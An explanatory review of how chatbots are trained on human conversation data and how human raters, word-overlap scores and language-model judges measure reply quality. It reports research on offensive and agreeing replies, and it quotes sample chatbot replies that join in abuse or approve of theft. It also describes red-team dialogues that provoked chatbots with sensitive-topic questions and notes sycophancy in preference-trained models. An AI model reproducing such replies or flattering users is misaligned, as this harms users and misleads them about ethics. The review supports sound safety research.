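# Human conversation as training data for chatbots, and the reliability of human and language-model judges of chatbot quality

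## How do chatbots learn from conversation, and how is their quality measured?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Early chatbots such as ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum presented in 1966 as an imitation of a psychotherapist, applied hand-written rules to whatever the user typed. Current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The replies depend on the text from which the network learned, some of which is conversation between people.

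Chatbots learn to sound natural from conversation corpora, which are large collections of recorded or written dialogues. But people in conversation often say things that would be bad advice from a chatbot, especially on an ethical problem. Chatbot replies are also hard to evaluate, because a conversation rarely has one correct next line. Developers have long paid people to rate replies, which is slow and produces conflicting ratings. Many now use other language models as raters, but these make systematic errors of their own.

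### Likelihood training

Likelihood training adjusts a model so that it gives high probability to the reply that actually followed in the data. Developers cut a corpus into pairs, each with a context (what the speakers have said so far) and the reply that came next. For each pair the model computes the probability of the reply's first token given the context, then of the second token given the context and the first, and so on to the end. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply:

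P(reply | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × … × P(token n | context, tokens 1 to n−1)

The loss is the negative logarithm of this number, and training changes the model's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over the corpus.

Suppose the corpus holds 100 forum conversations that open with a message like "My colleague pads his expense claims. Should I tell our manager?" In 70 of them the next person answers "Stay out of it", in 20 the next person makes a joke, and in 10 the next person advises checking the facts and then reporting the matter. The average loss is lowest, at 0.80 in natural logarithms, when the model gives these replies probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. A model that gave 0.80 to the careful advice and 0.10 to each of the others would have a loss of 2.09, and further training would push it back towards "Stay out of it". The calculation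 takes account of how often each reply occurs, but not whether the advice is sound. If the program then always outputs the most probable reply, it will never give the careful answer.

In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) brought next-step prediction to neural chatbots. They trained one model on helpdesk chats and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. The helpdesk model could sometimes help a user fix a fault. When a user asked the subtitle model what was immoral, it replied "the fact that you have a child". It also claimed to be a lawyer in one answer and a doctor in the next. Vinyals and Le acknowledged that predicting the next step doesn't capture the aim of human communication, which is usually longer term and involves exchanging information.

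Likelihood also favours replies that fit almost any context. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a model on 20 million conversation pairs from the same subtitle collection and asked it for its name. The model ranked "I don't know" above every actual name, with an average log-probability of −0.91 against −1.55 for "My name is Robert". "I don't know" follows many questions, while any particular name is rare. To correct for this, they penalised replies that are probable regardless of context, scoring each candidate by log P(reply | context) − λ log P(reply), where λ sets the size of the penalty. On Twitter data, a version of this score raised the ratio of distinct word pairs to total words produced from 0.107 to 0.175. The replies also became more specific to the question, though not necessarily better as advice.

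Likelihood training works well for predicting what people will say. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained models to produce the next thing a person would say in a conversation. When the models were trained for high scores from a language-model judge, their scores rose, but they gave less probability to the real human replies, and human readers less often picked the models' replies as the more human-like. Training directly on likelihood improved both measures. A developer can therefore use likelihood training to forecast what people will say, but needs another method to produce good advice.

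### Where the conversations come from

Reddit, a discussion site where users comment on one another's posts, supplies the most conversation data. A comment and the answer below it already form a context and a reply that a chatbot can learn from. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) started from a model already pre-trained on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit.

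Datasets of crowd-written dialogues are much smaller. Researchers pay online workers to chat under instructions, usually to teach a chatbot one skill. The same 2020 model was then trained on four such datasets: ConvAI2, in which the speakers have personalities and try to engage each other; Empathetic Dialogues; Wizard of Wikipedia, for knowledge; and Blended Skill Talk, which mixes the skills from the other three.

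Logs of people using chatbots are the newest type of conversation data. WildChat is a public collection of these logs, and *WildReward* (2026) extracts 186,000 usable instances of user feedback from its English and Chinese conversations. The logs show what people ask of chatbots and how they react to the answers, while Reddit threads show what people say to each other.

### Training today

Between 2019 and 2022, developers built chatbots by training models to predict text from Reddit, often followed by training on dialogues written by crowdworkers. Experiments on these now-outdated systems provide evidence about what models learn from such data, but not about how current products behave. Developers today train chatbots in three main stages, each of which uses conversation differently.

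Pre-training is likelihood training on general text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models train on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and encyclopedia articles, so conversation is mixed in with other web text. They then train on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, 5.9% of which come from a synthetic question-and-answer set named "Reddit To Flashcards".

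Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on selected prompts, with example answers for the model to imitate. The loss has the same form as before, except that only the tokens of the answer count towards it (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The guide cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues that 1,000 carefully chosen examples can match more than 50,000 noisy ones. Conversation is one of many kinds of data used at this stage. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the report on a model from Nvidia, lists multi-turn dialogue, role-play and safety alongside mathematics, coding and the use of software tools.

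According to *Large Language Models* (2026), preference training adds a different signal by using data on which answers people prefer. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons. Preferences can also come from sources other than paid raters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) mentions upvotes on Reddit comments and judgments by other AI systems, and the feedback in *WildReward* came from chat logs.

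The order of training steps after fine-tuning varies among the open models compared in *Represented but misread* (2026). OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, went through DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model, took these two steps in the opposite order. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) add a last stage for the smaller of their two models, which trains it to follow a published charter of principles. A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but not advice about a colleague's expense claims, so both training and testing for good advice depend on somebody's judgement of the answer.

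### Three ways to measure quality

The oldest automatic method scores the word overlap between the chatbot's reply and a reference reply, normally the one a person gave in the corpus. BLEU, a score that dialogue researchers borrowed from machine translation, calculates the proportion of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the chatbot's reply that also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers the result for replies shorter than the reference. If any proportion is zero, the score is zero unless the program adds a small correction.

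Measuring word overlap suits translation, where good versions of a sentence tend to share words, but many good replies in a conversation share none. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of a speaker who suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something active, while the chatbot's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies make sense, but the chatbot's scores 0 on BLEU. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) also attributes this failure to the lack of a "gold standard" reply to compare with in dialogue.

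Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings. They asked 25 volunteers from a computer science department to rate replies from 1 to 5. The replies were for 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, with five replies per context. They then computed rank correlations between the scores and the ratings, where 1 means that both put the replies in the same order and 0 means no relation. BLEU over one- and two-word sequences reached 0.36 on Twitter and 0.04 on Ubuntu. ROUGE, a similar score from research on text summaries, reached 0.12 and 0.05. Two random halves of the human panel correlated at about 0.95 on both corpora, so the raters shared a standard that the automatic scores did not capture. Twenty contexts per corpus is a small sample, and the chatbots were those of 2016, but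 the problem that a message can have many good replies does not depend on either.

Attempts to improve automatic scoring again required human ratings. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in their *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, describe a variant of BLEU that weights each reference reply by human ratings of it. Its correlation with human judgement was 0.48, against 0.32 for plain BLEU. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) presents a neural network trained to predict human ratings. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.41 for single replies and at 0.95 for the average scores of whole systems, though the second figure is based on only four systems. Word-overlap scores failed to rank those four systems in the same order as people did.

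Researchers use human ratings as the standard for checking automatic scores. An annotator, a person who labels or rates text according to instructions, either talks with the chatbot and scores the experience or reads a context and a reply and scores the reply. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator sees two answers and picks the better one. Deriu and colleagues describe a move from laboratory sessions to crowdsourcing platforms, where researchers can recruit many raters quickly. The result depends heavily on how the question is worded. For example, "I don't know" passes in most conversations when annotators are asked whether a reply is sensible, but fails when they are asked whether it is specific to the context.

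An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer prompts to do the work of a human annotator. The prompt contains the conversation, the criteria and the output format, and the model returns a score, a label or a choice between two answers, often with an explanation. The model doesn't need a reference reply, and a developer can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt. Its verdicts match people's more closely on some tasks than on others.

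### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. BLEU is perfectly reliable, since the same two texts always produce the same number, but the correlations above show that it has little validity for conversation. Likewise, if every annotator on a panel prefers the more flattering answer, the panel's ratings will be reliable but a poor measure of good advice. Low reliability still limits validity, because when two annotators give opposite labels to the same reply, either at least one of them has misjudged it or the instructions did not make clear which label to use.

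The simplest measure of reliability between two raters is raw agreement, the share of items on which they give the same label. It can mislead, because raters who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often raters would agree if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them to replies at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

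Suppose two raters label 100 chatbot replies as acceptable or unacceptable and agree on 80 of them. If each rater uses both labels equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. If each rater calls 90 replies acceptable, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11.

| | Labels split 50/50 | Both raters say "acceptable" 90% of the time |
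|---|---|---|
| Both say "acceptable" | 40 | 80 |
| Both say "unacceptable" | 40 | 0 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

Kappa is negative in the second case because the raters each flag ten replies as unacceptable but never flag the same one. Safety and ethics ratings often have this mix of many harmless replies and a few bad ones, and a report of 80% agreement would then hide that the raters agree on none of the bad ones. Kappa depends on how common each label is, so values from data sets with different mixes of labels are not directly comparable.

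Liu and colleagues reported a median kappa of about 0.55, which they interpreted as moderate to strong agreement. They excluded two of the 25 volunteers for having a kappa below 0.2 with the others. Excluding such raters is common, but it makes agreement look somewhat higher than it was among all 25. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, works with any number of raters, and handles missing ratings. On a numerical scale, it can treat small differences between ratings as less disagreement than large ones.

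## Why do human conversations give poor ethical guidance?

Likelihood training teaches a model to predict what people said next, so the ethical quality of its replies depends on who speaks and what they say. Some recorded conversation is abusive or prejudiced. People who reply to an offensive comment agree with it unusually often, reasoned objections are rare, and nobody in an online thread has the duties of an assistant. Even a corpus without these faults would show what people commonly say, which can differ from what they ought to say.

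### Offensive and biased speech

A model that learns from text containing insults will give insults some probability. But a reply can also do harm without using offensive words. Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen (2023), in *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*, distinguish replies that are offensive in themselves, such as "I hate you!", from replies that agree with a harmful statement and replies that give dangerous advice.

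Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, measured both insults and agreement with insults. They built ToxiChat, a dataset of 2,000 Reddit threads from May to October 2019, and had two language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, add a reply to each thread. DialoGPT's developers had trained it on 147 million Reddit threads, after removing those that contained offensive phrases. GPT-3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, predicted the next comment after an opening line that described the text as a Reddit conversation. Crowdworkers labelled a comment as offensive if it was toxic, rude or disrespectful towards a person or group, whether or not the writer intended it to be.

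They found 389 of GPT-3's 2,000 replies offensive and 179 of DialoGPT's. Reddit users were more offensive than either model. Profanity appeared in 3.35% of DialoGPT's offensive replies, against 39.59% for GPT-3 and 66.47% for Reddit users. Removing threads with offensive phrases had apparently reduced DialoGPT's swearing, but it still insulted people without swearing. The models' offensive replies more often targeted individuals and women, while Reddit users also attacked many other groups.

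The models did not always do better than people. In 500 test threads that ended in an offensive comment, an automatic classifier marked 41.0% of GPT-3's replies and 29.6% of DialoGPT's as offensive. It marked 29.8% of Reddit users' replies as offensive in a different set of offensive threads. GPT-3's replies averaged 24 words and the users' averaged 13, which may explain part of the difference.

Harm that depends on context is harder to find in a corpus. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected about 11,000 pairs of messages and replies, most of them from Reddit. Annotators first saw each reply alone, and the researchers kept only the replies that looked harmless. Other annotators then judged each reply together with the message before it. "I think so" is harmless in most conversations, but not as an answer to a racist generalisation. Existing tools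 for detecting toxic text performed badly on these pairs, so a developer who searches a corpus for offensive sentences will miss many harmful exchanges.

### Who answers an offensive comment

ToxiChat's main finding is that 41.62% of human replies agreed with offensive comments, while 12.89% agreed with safe ones. Five crowdworkers read each thread and marked whether each comment agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards every earlier one. Baheti and colleagues counted a reply as agreeing if at least two workers marked it that way. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

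The workers gave the same stance label 85.1% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22. Most replies are neutral, so raters would often match by chance. For offensiveness, raw agreement was 82.8% and alpha was 0.42. The combined labels closely matched those of a careful in-house annotator on 40 threads, with F1 scores of 0.94 for stance and 0.91 for offensiveness. (F1 combines the share of true cases that a method finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct. A perfect score is 1.) Random labelling errors can't explain the gap between 41.62% and 12.89%, because they would narrow it.

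The choice of threads may have widened the gap. Half of the 2,000 threads came from subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that earlier studies or Reddit users had identified as toxic. The researchers also chose half of the threads because a classifier rated the last comment as probably offensive. In ToxiChat, 90.7% of the replies that agreed with an offensive comment were offensive too, so selecting threads that end offensively also brings in many agreeing replies.

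To test the pattern at scale, Baheti and colleagues trained classifiers on ToxiChat and ran them on 5 million Reddit threads written over six months. Users agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with safe ones. But the classifiers had learned from the same crowdworkers' labels and were weak at recognising agreement, with an F1 of 0.41 on neighbouring comments in the test set. The researchers therefore counted only confident predictions, which left 27% of replies to offensive comments unclassified, compared with 9% of replies to safe ones. These limitations make the size of the difference less certain than its direction.

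Baheti and colleagues suggest that Reddit users hesitate to engage with an offensive comment unless they agree with it. This is a hypothesis, because the dataset contains no information about people who read a comment and didn't reply. A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong such self-selection could be. Suppose 1,000 people read an offensive comment, of whom 100 agree with it and 900 disapprove. If 20% of those who agree write a reply, and 3% of those who disapprove, the comment receives 20 agreeing replies and 27 critical ones:

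P(agree | reply) = P(reply | agree) × P(agree) / P(reply) = 0.20 × 0.10 / 0.047 = 0.43

Agreement makes up 43% of the replies, although only 10% of readers agree.

Other explanations also fit the figures. People with similar views gather in the same forums, so most readers of an offensive comment there may really agree with it. Offensive comments also tend to express an opinion, while many safe comments ask a question or tell a story and leave little to agree with. A model trained on the thread learns the same behaviour whichever explanation is right, because the training data contain only the replies. Its tendency to agree is therefore poor evidence of what most people think.

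### Few examples of constructive disagreement

To avoid agreeing with offensive comments, a chatbot needs examples of other replies. In ToxiChat, neutral labels outnumber agreeing ones by about ten to one and disagreeing ones by about forty to one. Baheti and colleagues' classifier confidently identified only about 10,000 disagreeing replies in their 5 million threads, or one for every 500 threads. The true number is higher, since classifiers often miss indirect disagreement such as a sarcastic "Oh really?". But sarcasm is a poor model for an assistant, which needs examples of people who object without insult and explain why. ProsocialDialog, a later dataset of constructive replies to problematic messages, was built in response to a similar finding that existing corpora are mostly agreeable.

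Training on polite conversation doesn't solve this. Facebook pre-trained its chatbot Blender on Reddit threads and then trained it further on about 5,000 polite conversations between crowdworkers. Baheti and colleagues compared Blender with DialoGPT and with a version of DialoGPT they had trained further on replies their classifiers labelled both safe and neutral. Two annotators judged the chatbots' replies to 250 offensive threads, and a third person settled their disagreements.

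| Model | Agrees | Disagrees | Neutral | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 21.2% | 7.2% | 71.6% | 26.0% |
| Blender | 26.0% | 14.4% | 59.6% | 13.6% |
| DialoGPT with further training on safe, neutral replies | 17.2% | 8.4% | 74.4% | 18.4% |

Blender was the least offensive model and agreed most often. It often opened with phrases like "I know right?", and in a thread abusing a man named Blake it replied "I hope he gets what's coming to him." Across 250 threads, Blender agreed in 12 more replies than DialoGPT, a difference that could be chance. On 500 threads, the classifier found a larger gap in the same direction, with Blender agreeing 24.2% of the time and DialoGPT 13.8%. Blender also disagreed twice as often as DialoGPT, so its polite training seems to have made it more likely to take a side.

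The further training cut DialoGPT's agreement by 19% and its offensive replies by 29%, relative to the original rates. Disagreement hardly changed. The researchers had left disagreeing replies out of the training examples because there were so few, and the model mostly avoided taking a position. Avoiding a position is better than joining in an insult, but it is less useful to someone who asks whether to report a colleague's false expense claims and needs a reasoned answer.

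### An assistant's duties

Advice that is acceptable from one speaker can be unacceptable from another. Sun and colleagues applied this principle to medicine by using answers from MedDialog, a collection of medical consultations, as examples of unsafe replies for a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot has no professional qualification. Their rule is strict because it rejects even correct answers, and a developer might prefer a chatbot that answers the question and recommends seeing a doctor. To choose either policy, the developer has to decide what the chatbot's role is, and can't learn that from the consultations.

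Forum users have few obligations to one another. A stranger can ignore a worrying message, make a joke or take the writer's side after hearing one version of a quarrel. People bring some of the same problems to chatbots, including serious ones. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an analysis of 3,200 mental-health conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot for casual talk. Crisis messages, including some about suicide and homicide, appeared in 37% of the conversations. In a separate experiment, researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps and classed more than half of the replies as unhelpful or risky. The researchers did not trace these failures to training data, but they were testing whether the apps responded helpfully and safely to people in crisis, which ordinary forum users have no duty to do.

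People also behave differently towards chatbots. A survey of chatbot design, *How should my chatbot interact?* (2019), states that chatbots are more likely than humans to be targets of profanity. The claim comes from *A comparison between human–human online conversations and human–chatbot conversations* (Hill, Ford and Farreras, 2015), which compared online conversations between people with conversations between people and Cleverbot. The two sets came from unrelated settings, so the setting may explain some of the difference.

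A closer comparison comes from customer service, where a study described in *Who Accommodates Whom?* found that users' messages to assistants based on language models were 14.5% less polite and 5.3% less grammatically fluent than messages to human staff. The study examined only the user's first message, so nothing the assistant said could have provoked rudeness. But being less polite is much milder than being abusive.

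Estimates of abuse vary widely. *Let's Change the Subject* (2019) found abuse in about 5% of a corpus of 600,000 conversations with customers in the United States, most of it sexually explicit, and cites earlier figures of 11% and 30%. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait et al., 2018) cites a range from 10% to over 40% of people's comments to artificial agents. These figures count different things. The 5% comes from a keyword search, which misses abuse phrased in ordinary words and can wrongly count harmless uses of a rude word.

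Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, argue that nobody can measure how often people insult commercial assistants, because the companies don't publish the conversations. The 600,000 customer conversations are a partial exception, but they don't cover every product. Lima and Morisseau add that some insults are playful. In a study they describe, De Angeli and Brahnam found that insults and sexual comments to the chatbot Jabberwacky were far more frequent and aggressive than between people, and concluded that users knew their words were harmless. They also cite Strait and colleagues, who found that people who abused robots were more often abusive on Twitter too, so the behaviour may come largely from a particular group of users.

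Conversations between people therefore do little to prepare a chatbot for the abuse it will receive, and the responses they contain may be unsuitable. A person called a troll on a forum may well return the insult, which Sun and colleagues class as unsafe in a chatbot. Accepting the abuse is no better. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) used an automatic moderation tool to score the turns in conversations between people and chatbots, and recorded when each side first passed a threshold for harmful content. Users passed it more often than chatbots in all four categories of harm. The chatbots tended to react to users' harmful messages by playing along instead of discouraging them.

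Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users, on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist messages. Tay's users knew that they were talking to a machine and could choose messages to corrupt it, so Tay is weaker evidence that chatbots absorb the prejudices of ordinary conversation than people often claim. DialoGPT's offensive replies are better evidence of what a model picks up without an attack, because its training data came from people who were talking to one another.

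The remedies for the two problems also differ. In *A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants*, users taught a chatbot called Safebot new replies and could mark one another's contributions as offensive. After other users repeatedly marked replies taught by two participants, the system removed everything those two had contributed. Blocking individuals works when a few people supply the bad material, but it would do little about a forum where the people who reply commonly agree with insults.

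### Does frequency show what is right?

Suppose a developer removed every insult from a corpus, corrected for self-selection and kept only conversations in which people offered sincere advice. Likelihood training would then estimate how often sincere people give each answer. To conclude that the most common answer is right, the developer would also have to assume that most people get the question right. In the eighteenth century, David Hume described this gap between facts about what people do and conclusions about what they ought to do.

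In Galetzka and colleagues' formal account, whether a reply is socially acceptable depends on the reply, the conversation so far, any private information the speaker has, and a set of social rules. Likelihood training estimates P(reply | context), which has no separate term for the rules, so the model has to infer them from examples of people following and breaking them, usually without labels to distinguish the two.

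How often people give an answer can still be evidence that it is right. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters on a yes-or-no question judge independently, and each is right more often than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Comment threads don't meet these conditions. People read earlier replies before they write, decide for themselves whether to take part, and often write to amuse others or to support a friend. On a moral question, there may also be no agreed way to check whether most people are right.

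In *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*, Browning and LeCun write that the only wrong reply for GPT-3 is a statistically unlikely one. Racist tirades and conspiracy theories are not unlikely, since people post them on Reddit and elsewhere. Most people could say the same things but don't, partly because others would hold them to account. Sometimes the right course is to say nothing, and a corpus of replies doesn't record when people did that.

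One answer to this argument is that human text also contains condemnation, apology and moral reasoning, so a model can learn norms from the same data. Galetzka and colleagues describe evidence for this from Schick and colleagues, who placed a question such as "Does the above text contain toxicity?" after a passage and compared the probabilities that a language model gave to "yes" and "no". The largest version of Google's T5 model reached an accuracy of up to 87.3%, so it could often recognise what people would call toxic.

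Recognising a toxic comment and replying well to it are separate tasks. A model can give high probability to "yes" when asked whether a comment is toxic, and also to a reply that agrees with the comment when asked for the next one in the thread. Both predictions match human text. Schick and colleagues had to add a step that used the model's answers to steer it away from toxic words. The model already had the moral knowledge, but likelihood training alone gave that knowledge no priority over other patterns in the data. Moral arguments in human text also reach opposing conclusions, and counting them doesn't show which is sound.

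Browning and LeCun go further and doubt that chatbots can be trustworthy social agents without some concern for their reputation. The argument about frequency doesn't establish that they need this concern. A user who wants good advice needs it to be dependable, and training and testing might make it so even if the system doesn't care what anyone thinks of it. Browning and LeCun's examples of erratic behaviour date from when Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard had just begun to use conversational AI, so they are weak evidence about later systems.

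They also acknowledge that ChatGPT went through preference training, which favours answers that people judge appropriate. That is closer to checking whether an answer is right. But people can approve of an answer because it agrees with them, and *Who Accommodates Whom?* notes that models trained on human feedback tend to validate what users say. Researchers call this sycophancy when it makes answers less accurate or advice worse.

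## Can the data be cleaned or rewritten?

The simplest way to improve conversation data is to delete harmful exchanges before training. Developers have also replaced bad replies with harmless ones and paid people to write new dialogues. More recently, they have used language models to write or select training answers according to written principles.

### Deleting harmful exchanges

Xu and colleagues tested two ways of filtering the Reddit data behind Facebook's chatbot Blender. Both use a safety classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to mark messages as safe or unsafe. Filtering by utterance removes a pair of messages if the classifier flags either the context or the reply. Filtering by author removes everything a user wrote if the classifier flags more than 12% of that user's posts.

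One example pair begins "Holy f*ck he's ugly", and the reply is "So are you!" In another, a speaker asks whether it is acceptable to hate everyone, and the other answers "I accept that I hate you too." Filtering by utterance deletes both pairs and keeps a harmless exchange about the names of two cats.

The utterance filter kept 70% of the data and the author filter kept 30%. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on each filtered set and another on all the data, then ran an automatic classifier on the models' replies to Reddit threads. The classifier flagged 15.9% of replies from the unfiltered model, 11.1% from the author-filtered model and 5.8% from the utterance-filtered model. Xu and colleagues suggest that the author filter did worse, despite removing more data, because many users who rarely write anything offensive stay under the 12% limit, so their occasional insults remain. After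 both filtered models trained further on crowd-written dialogues, their results were similar, with 6.4% of replies flagged for the author filter and 6.8% for the utterance filter. All these figures come from the classifier, because people did not rate the filtered models.

Stricter filtering removes more data. Peng, Galley and colleagues (2022) describe in *GODEL* how Microsoft prepared Reddit conversations for a chatbot of the same name. They removed messages containing blocked words, replies that looked like trolling (for example, because many users had voted them down), and whole forums that Reddit had banned or marked as unsuitable for work. This left 25% of the original dataset. They acknowledge that the data still contained social bias expressed without openly offensive words, and that GODEL may still produce harmful replies.

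Blocking words as the chatbot writes has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues stopped Blender from producing any word on a list. The classifier flagged 10.0% of Blender's replies to Reddit threads without blocking, 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another.

### No learned answer to hostility

Even a perfect filter would leave the model untrained in answering hostility. If a developer deletes every pair with a hostile context, no remaining term in the average loss depends on how the model responds to one. The model then has to extend what it learned from friendly conversations, in which people mostly agree. Xu and colleagues add that their models often copy words from the user's message, so a model that has never seen an insult may repeat one.

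Bot-Adversarial Dialogue is a set of 5,784 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked each label. The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of inoffensive ones. Open questions about sensitive topics worked better than swearing. When new instructions told workers to ask such questions, the chatbots gave more unsafe replies even though the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages.

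Xu and colleagues kept 180 of these conversations as a test. Each chatbot continued them, and three people judged every reply. Further training on polite, crowd-written dialogues had made Blender safer in ordinary chat, where the share of flagged replies fell from 8.1% to 1.8%. The training did not help under attack, where people judged 57.2% of replies safe before it and 55.0% after.

Blender had already been trained on Reddit data containing plenty of hostility, so its result does not show the effect of deletion alone. DialoGPT is a closer case because its developers had removed offensive forums from the training data. It gave safe replies 52.8% of the time. Gehman and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that training on cleaned text reduces unprompted toxic language but leaves models vulnerable to prompts that invite it. Cleaning the data helps in ordinary conversation, but a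 chatbot still needs examples of how to respond to hostile users.

### Replacing the reply

One option is to leave the chatbot unchanged and add a safety classifier that checks the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If it flags either, the program discards the draft and sends a fixed apology or changes the subject to a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087. Developers can improve the classifier without retraining the chatbot. But anyone who downloads an openly released chatbot can remove the classifier, and running two models takes more computing power.

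"Baked-in" safety moves the same behaviour into the training data. When the classifier flags a pair, the developer keeps the context and replaces the reply. The new reply to the remark about the ugly man offers to talk about paddleboarding, and the new reply to the question about hating everyone offers to talk about the American shop chain Party City. The developer then trains the chatbot as usual, and the finished chatbot no longer needs the classifier.

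Xu and colleagues measured safety on the 180 adversarial conversations. To measure engagingness, they showed crowdworkers one conversation with the modified chatbot and one with unmodified Blender, and asked which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation.

| System | Safe replies under attack | Preferred to unmodified Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Blender, unmodified | 55.0% | – |
| DialoGPT | 52.8% | 24% |
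| Blender with a general safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Blender with a classifier also trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 94.4% | 47% |
| The same, with a second classifier for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% |
| Blender with further training on replaced replies | 75.6% | 46% |
| Blender trained from scratch with replaced replies | 68.3% | 45% |

Of these preferences, only DialoGPT's differs significantly from an even split. Replacing replies made Blender much safer, but the separate classifiers did better. The classifier trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue had an advantage because its training data and the test conversations came from the same collection, so its lead might shrink against other kinds of attack.

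The engagingness scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from ordinary chats in which the safety measures rarely acted. The chatbot with 94.4% safe replies changed the subject in only 0.3% of its turns, so the raters hardly saw how it handles difficult messages. On Reddit threads, the version of Blender trained further on replaced replies changed the subject 66.1% of the time. Xu and colleagues could adjust this rate by changing how often training drew on replaced examples. At the lowest setting, the chatbot changed the subject in 0.2% of its replies, and the automatic classifier flagged 7.5% of all its replies. At the setting they chose, the classifier flagged 0.9%.

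Changing the subject counts as safe in these tests, but it offers no ethical guidance. In one test conversation, a user says he goes to the park to see whether he can take people's belongings while they aren't looking. Unmodified Blender replies that this sounds like a lot of fun. The version with the best single classifier suggests talking about Cheetos. Neither tells him stealing is wrong or asks why he does it.

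The classifier also missed some moral questions. When a user asked whether the chatbot would kill someone if nobody could see, both versions called it a tough question and said they didn't know if they could do it. The classifier may have missed this exchange because it contains no insult or slur. A chatbot needs examples of moral reasoning to answer such questions, and the previous section showed how rare constructive disagreement is on Reddit.

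### Dialogues written for the purpose

Researchers have filled this gap by asking people to write down the moral rule that applies to a remark. In *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) call this a rule of thumb. It contains a judgement and an action, as in "Breaking the law is wrong", and must be general but detailed enough to make sense outside the conversation.

They started with nearly 5 million questions from AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions. They kept a question only if it and its top answer each contained a word associated with morality and a strongly subjective word. Three chatbots, including Blender and DialoGPT, answered each of the remaining 217,700 questions. After further filtering, crowdworkers in the United States annotated 38,000 randomly selected question-and-answer pairs.

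Three workers independently reviewed each pair. Each wrote a rule of thumb and marked whether the chatbot's answer agreed with it. They also estimated what share of people worldwide would accept the rule, rated how serious it would be to break it, and wrote a better answer. The corpus contains 99,000 distinct rules, and rules for the same exchange can contradict one another. For example, when a chatbot says that it smokes marijuana to relax, one rule is against using harmful substances, while another permits recreational drugs.

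Ziems and colleagues trained models to generate rules for new exchanges, but did not train a chatbot on the corpus. On average, their best model's rules were about as relevant as those written by people, but nearly 28% of the model's rules were irrelevant.

In *MoralDial*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assembled the corpus's questions, answers and rules into short discussions for training chatbots. In some, the chatbot answers a question, the user asks why, and the chatbot gives the rule behind its answer. In others, the chatbot gives a bad answer, the user objects by stating a rule, and the chatbot revises what it said. They trained a version of Blender on these discussions mixed with ordinary dialogue. People then talked to it freely and rated how widely others would accept the moral views it expressed, from 1 for nobody to 5 for everybody. The average rating rose from 3.05 to 3.55.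 The share of replies that made sense stayed at 75%, so the moral training did not damage ordinary conversation. But the scale measures how popular a view is, so a chatbot could score higher by repeating majority opinions.

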